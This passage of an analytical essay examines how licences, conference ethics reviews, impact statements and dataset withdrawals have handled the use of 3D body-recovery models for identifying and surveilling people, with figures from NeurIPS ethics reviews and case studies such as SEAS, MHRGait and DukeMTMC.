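It is less clear whether Meta's licence covers a recogniser trained on recovered poses. Its definition of the covered materials lists the model, its code and its documentation, but not the poses that the model produces. A court would have to decide whether a separate network trained on those poses is a derivative work. If it is not, Meta's terms would not bind the recogniser's buyers.

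Even a broad training ban binds only those who accept it. Suppose a lab breaks the SMPL-X terms to train a recogniser that, like SEAS, contains no body model once trained. Max Planck could take action against the lab, but a police force that later buys the recogniser never agreed to the terms and may not know the lab broke them.

A lab could also avoid the SMPL-X licence by writing its own software from published papers, since copyright does not protect ideas. But the Max Planck Society holds a US patent on the SMPL model, granted in 2019, which could still cover such software. Using MHR instead would avoid the SMPL licence and might avoid the patent, depending on how broadly a court interpreted it.

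There is no well-known case of Max Planck or Meta enforcing these restrictions against someone using a body model for surveillance, though a private warning or refused download would leave little public trace. The SMPL-X licence encourages users to report how they use the software but does not require it. Meta requires people who publish research using its model to acknowledge the model. This makes academic work such as MHRGait easy to find, but it does not reveal use by a company or agency that publishes nothing.

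## Whether conference impact requirements have caught this research

Licence terms apply only once someone has released a model, but conferences can sometimes intervene earlier. Most research on 3D bodies goes through peer review, and since 2020 several large conferences have asked researchers to consider how their work could cause harm. Authors may disclose a risk in the paper, reviewers may flag it to the organisers, or the organisers may require changes or refuse the paper. There is a little evidence that authors have disclosed the surveillance risks of recovered bodies. The organisers' public accounts of ethics review include no case of organisers changing or refusing a body-recovery paper because of those risks.

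### What NeurIPS requires

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its possible benefits and harms to society. Technical reviewers could refer a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. In 2021, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, according to *AI Ethics Statements*, a study of the 2020 statements. In the accompanying guidelines, NeurIPS (2021) also asked authors whether their data could identify people.

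NeurIPS still requires the checklist, but authors do not have to write a section on broader impacts. They can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. The conference's code of ethics "strongly" discourages work that could deny people their right to privacy. Under the code, developers should release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

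Under the code's passage on surveillance, researchers should consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and surveillance should not be used to predict gender, race or other protected characteristics, or to endanger anyone's well-being. The passage does not mention recognising individuals, so software that recognised a shopper on every camera in a shop might not conflict with it, whereas software that guessed her sex from surveillance video clearly would.

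Ethics reviewers only give advice. NeurIPS (2026) leaves decisions to the ordinary programme committee, which may reject a paper for gross violations of the code but says it rarely does. Each ethics reviewer handles up to five papers, and the main review period lasts two weeks. An ethics review becomes public only if the conference accepts the paper and its authors agree, so outsiders cannot see what happened to most flagged papers.

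### What other conferences require

The table compares the current rules at NeurIPS with those at ICML, another large machine learning conference, and at two of the main computer vision conferences, CVPR and ECCV.

| Conference | Discussion of possible harms | Power to reject on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required, separate section optional | Yes, in rare cases |
| ICML 2026 | Statement required, but a stock sentence will do | Yes, in extreme cases |
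| CVPR 2026 | Encouraged | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| ECCV 2026 | Expected if the risks are significant | Yes, in exceptional cases |

ICML's written requirement is the strictest, but it is easy to meet. If a paper's consequences are the usual ones for machine learning research, its authors may copy a sentence saying that their work has many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether their work needs more discussion and warns that ethics reviewers will see the sentence if someone flags the paper. Its guidance on flagging harmful applications uses weapons as the example, which may not prompt a reviewer to think of pose estimation.

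CVPR, the most important conference for body recovery research, gives authors and reviewers inconsistent instructions. It tells authors that a paper with significant potential harms "should include" a discussion of them. But it tells reviewers not to reject a paper just because it lacks one, since the conference has no formal policy "(yet)". It does ask reviewers to count a meaningful discussion in the paper's favour.

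The page limit weakens that incentive. CVPR rejects papers longer than eight pages without reviewing them, so a paragraph on surveillance in the main text takes space from the results. ICML, by contrast, does not count its impact statement towards the limit. Authors often skip optional discussions. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, 90 of 572 long papers had a section on ethics or social impact in 2021, and 141 of 604 in 2022.

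CVPR adapted its 2022 guidelines from those of NeurIPS, and ECCV later adapted its own from CVPR's. The two vision conferences now ask authors whether their work could "develop or extend harmful forms of surveillance". Their examples are criminal profiling and using bulk surveillance data to predict immigration status or other protected categories. Someone who develops 3D avatars could reasonably conclude from those examples that the question doesn't apply to their work.

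A third major vision conference, ICCV, has used the same system of flags and an advisory committee, according to its *Ethics Guidelines* for 2023. WACV, a smaller vision conference, urges authors to consult its ethics guidelines. In language technology, ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists. Readers can then compare what authors predicted with how others later used the work.

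### What authors wrote

The 2020 NeurIPS impact statements are the best record of what researchers write when they are required to discuss impact. *AI Ethics Statements* collected the statements from all of that year's papers and compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. It concluded that impact statement requirements need better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read a sample of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that privacy was a recurring concern, along with bias, jobs and the environment.

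An impact statement can mention privacy and still misjudge the risk. In *3D Multi-bodies*, Biggs and colleagues (2020) present a system that recovers several plausible bodies from one ambiguous image. In their impact statement, they accept that bad actors could misuse software that understands people. They also say that their method is not a biometric, because body shape and pose are not enough to identify someone uniquely and the method does not reconstruct facial features.

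For a single image, that was a fair judgement, as SRI's later experiment with shape parameters suggests. But the statement does not cover cases where someone has video or only a few candidates. In the same year, Li and colleagues used shape parameters recovered from video to recognise people in a laboratory. The NeurIPS requirement led Biggs and colleagues to address the right question, but it did not require anyone to test their answer.

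### What happened to flagged papers

NeurIPS has published more about its ethics reviews than the other conferences in the table. Computational Complexity (2021), a computer science blog, quotes the organisers' figures for 2020. Later figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and an account by NeurIPS (2023). The table covers the main part of the conference.

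| Year | Papers flagged | Flagged for privacy or security | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | Not given | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 | 51 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 419, or 362 in a later count | 63 | Not given |
| 2023 | 395 | 91 | Not given |

The 2020 number is low partly because ethics reviewers saw only papers likely to be accepted, while from 2021 they saw every flagged paper. The "privacy or security" category also includes problems like using people's data without consent, so these figures do not show how many papers raised concerns about surveillance.

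Ethics review rarely affected whether NeurIPS published a paper in 2021. Out of 9,122 submissions, the organisers imposed ethical conditions on eight, all of which eventually appeared. They rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.

Bengio and colleagues list biometric surveillance, such as face and voice recognition, among the most common ethical issues. In many cases, ethics reviewers only asked authors to discuss the problem, which mainly informs readers. Some asked for changes that could make misuse harder, such as using a different dataset or limiting who could obtain the code.

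Reviewers examined datasets more closely. In 2022, they flagged 81 papers in the separate datasets and benchmarks track, and ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31. In four of those papers, the problems were serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

### What reviewers missed

Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reviews it. In 2021, the organisers gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one committee had about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

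The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. When two of them read the same paper, both saw an ethical problem in about 39 percent of cases, neither did in 35 percent, and they disagreed in the other 26 percent. Bengio and colleagues also found that reviewers had flagged some papers for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as badly presented results.

Late in the 2021 review process, the organisers searched all submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance, and on generating faces or voices, that reviewers should have flagged but had not. Luccioni and colleagues ran a similar search in 2022, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition".

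A search for those terms could find a paper on tracking suspects but would probably miss much of the work on body recovery. Yang and colleagues, for example, introduce SAM 3D Body as useful for robotics and biomechanics. The word list that Kalluri and colleagues applied to patents would instead flag almost any paper about human bodies.

Conferences could not send every paper about human bodies to ethics reviewers. About 70 percent of the CVPR papers that Kalluri and colleagues read closely dealt with bodies or body parts. If the same share of 10,000 submissions did, and two ethics reviewers read each of those papers, a conference would need 2,800 ethics reviewers taking five papers each, compared with the 396 NeurIPS had in 2023.

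### Five papers on human bodies

The table shows how five papers present their purpose and risks. They illustrate how authors can respond to different rules, but five papers are too few to show how common each approach is.

| Paper or system | Where it appeared | Rule on discussing harms | Stated purpose or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3D Multi-bodies* | NeurIPS 2020 | Required | Says shape and pose cannot uniquely identify someone |
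| Gait3D | CVPR 2022 | Strongly encouraged | Identifies people; withholds video to protect privacy |
| SEAS | CVPR 2024 | Encouraged | Identifies people; main text does not discuss misuse |
| SAM 3D Body | Posted online by Meta | None for posting | Presents robotics and biomechanics as uses |
| MHRGait | Posted online | None for posting | Identifies people without their active cooperation |

Authors can do more than write an impact statement. Zheng and colleagues withheld the supermarket video behind Gait3D, which reduced what others could learn about the shoppers, although the dataset was still meant to help software recognise people.

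Zhu and colleagues do not discuss privacy or misuse in the eight-page main text of the SEAS paper, though they do discuss how SEAS is limited by the quality of the recovered body shape. In its guidelines that year, CVPR advised authors to weigh the benefits against the harms if they could not separate their contribution from a questionable application. That advice seems to apply to SEAS, because re-identification is its whole purpose.

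Reviewers probably did not see the note about IARPA's funding, which is the clearest sign of who wanted the research. CVPR reviews papers anonymously and tells authors to leave out grant numbers because these could identify them. NeurIPS tells authors to leave out all acknowledgements. Anonymity makes technical review fairer, but organisers could still ask authors to tick a box if a military, police or intelligence agency paid for the work.

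CVPR also never publishes its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone flagged Gait3D or SEAS, even if the published papers do not mention the issue.

*MHRGait* presents it as an advantage that gait recognition works "at a distance and without requiring active cooperation", which also makes it useful for covert surveillance. A warning would give readers the same fact, but it would also have to explain who might be harmed and how.

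Even if a conference's reviewers notice the danger, they may be too late to stop a release, because CVPR and ICML both let authors post a paper online before review. Someone could download the paper and any code released with it months before an ethics reviewer reads it, and rejecting the paper would not remove those copies.

### From a pose estimator to a biometric

Neural Localizer Fields, a NeurIPS 2024 paper on estimating human pose and body shape, is a good test of what authors and reviewers could be expected to foresee. Its network estimates the 3D position of any point a user chooses on or inside the body, so developers can train it on many datasets even if each marks different joints.

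Two years later, Šimún and colleagues in Brno used the body-recovery model to identify people by their body proportions, with forensic and security work in mind. They did not have to change the model or ask its developers for help.

Neural Localizer Fields could not have predicted that this particular group would use its model, but it could have anticipated that someone would try to identify people with a model like it. By 2024, other researchers had already built recognisers on HMR and VIBE, which were also pose and shape estimators. Checking which papers cited HMR and VIBE would have revealed this pattern.

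A reviewer who noticed this pattern in 2024 could at least have asked for a short warning that others had used 3D bodies recovered from images to identify people. The warning would not have stopped the Brno study, but it could have helped a clinic that was about to publish its patients' 3D bodies in the belief that they were anonymous.

Asking the developers to measure the risk would have been more useful. They could have run their model on several images of each person in a public dataset, then tested how often software could match bodies recovered from the same person. The Brno study did something similar, so the test is practical. Publishing the result would somewhat help people who want to build recognisers, but unlike most clinics, they can run the test themselves.

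The reviewer could also have asked for restrictions on who could download the model. The NeurIPS code supports this for models with a high risk of misuse, but a high risk would have been hard to show here because body proportions are an unreliable way to identify people. Restricting access would also have made the model harder to use in medicine and animation.

Rejecting the paper would have achieved the least, because other body-recovery models were already available and the Brno researchers could have used one of them, perhaps with lower accuracy. NeurIPS told its ethics reviewers that year that they could conclude a paper raised no concern, and that authors did not have to resolve a risk completely, so a reviewer could probably have expected a warning at most.

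CVPR's guidelines acknowledge that most papers describe methods with many uses, and that harm often results from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. The Brno system, for example, depended on the SMPL body model and its training data as well as on Neural Localizer Fields.

### Datasets that their creators withdrew

Conferences have been stricter about some of the data used to train and test these systems. The best-known example is DukeMTMC, recordings of people walking around Duke University's campus in 2014. Researchers made it to test software that follows people between cameras, and others turned it into DukeMTMC-ReID, a popular benchmark for person re-identification. The creators withdrew the recordings in 2019 after an outside investigation drew attention to them. Duke said the researchers had filmed outdoors and made the data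 public, which departed from the plan its ethics board had approved.

Withdrawing a dataset does not delete the copies people already have. Two years after DukeMTMC was withdrawn, Bengio and colleagues still found NeurIPS submissions that used it and other withdrawn datasets. Reviewers had missed some of these submissions, which the organisers found by searching for the datasets' names. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC or one of two face datasets. They found that datasets and models derived from the originals can create further ethical problems.

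Peer review can keep a withdrawn dataset in use. Researchers usually show that a new method works by comparing it with older ones on the same benchmark, and reviewers may ask for missing comparisons. CVPR now forbids reviewers from requiring results on a withdrawn dataset. Authors may use one only if they explain in detail why they need to, for example because no other fair comparison is possible. NeurIPS provides a list of withdrawn datasets and allows their use only for audits or critical assessment.

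These rules are easier to enforce than a general instruction to think about surveillance, because a paper normally has to name its datasets. The SEAS paper reports results on four re-identification benchmarks and does not include DukeMTMC-ReID, as we would expect if the rule worked. Zhu and colleagues may have had other reasons for their choice, though.

The rules can still miss a developer who starts with a network that someone else trained on DukeMTMC and never handles the recordings. They also depend on whether a dataset's creators withdraw it. If they don't, CVPR encourages but does not require other researchers to check whether the people in it consented. Two datasets recorded in the same way could therefore face different rules because only one was withdrawn.

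### Ritual or reflection

Impact statements can look like a formality. ICML lets authors copy theirs, and CVPR does not require one. At NeurIPS in 2021, authors replied to only 31 percent of the ethics reviews. In 82 percent of the papers that two ethics reviewers read, at least one thought the authors had failed to acknowledge a problem, though the other often disagreed.

The figures may understate authors' interest, because some may have revised their papers without replying and others withdrew them. Bengio and colleagues say that some authors made significant improvements. They describe ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", so a low rejection rate is not a failure by their own standard. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for starting their own ethics reviews.

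There is little direct evidence that writing a statement changes what researchers do next. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) asked researchers how they had responded to the first NeurIPS requirement, but it used a public online survey, which people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. A study of what authors did afterwards would be more informative. It could check, for example, whether those who had written about misuse were more likely to test for it or restrict their models.

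A specific impact statement about body recovery would be worth having even if it changed nobody's behaviour. It could state which of a model's outputs stay constant for one person, whether anyone has used similar outputs to identify people, and how many people were in the gallery searched for a match. Hospitals and regulators could use those details, but they would learn nothing from a general warning that any technology can be misused.

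### Earlier review

Ethics reviewers at a conference see a project after the researchers have chosen the data, trained the model and decided what to measure. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) therefore proposes reviewing projects before they receive funding, when researchers can still change their plans.

One of Stanford University's AI grant programmes required applicants to describe the risks of their project and how they would reduce them, and to complete a panel review before they could receive the money. In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and dual use was among the problems it raised most often. In a survey of participating researchers, 58 percent said that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all said they were willing to go through it again. Researchers who hoped to receive more grants had a reason to answer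 favourably.

A panel like Stanford's could have asked the developers of a pose estimator to include an identification test in their plans, but it would have had as much trouble as a conference reviewer predicting who would use the model. It also could not have reviewed SAM 3D Body, which Meta developed itself. Intelligence funding is a different problem because IARPA wants the research it funds to identify people. A university could still review such a contract, but it would have to be willing to turn down the money.

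Reviewers could also focus on papers whose stated purpose is to recognise people. The MHRGait and SEAS teams know much more about how well their systems identify someone than Meta or the SMPL team do. A conference could require recognition papers to report how often the system wrongly matches people who are not in the gallery, whether its errors vary with age, sex or disability, and whether the people in its data consented. Reviewers could check all of this without predicting how anyone will use the work.
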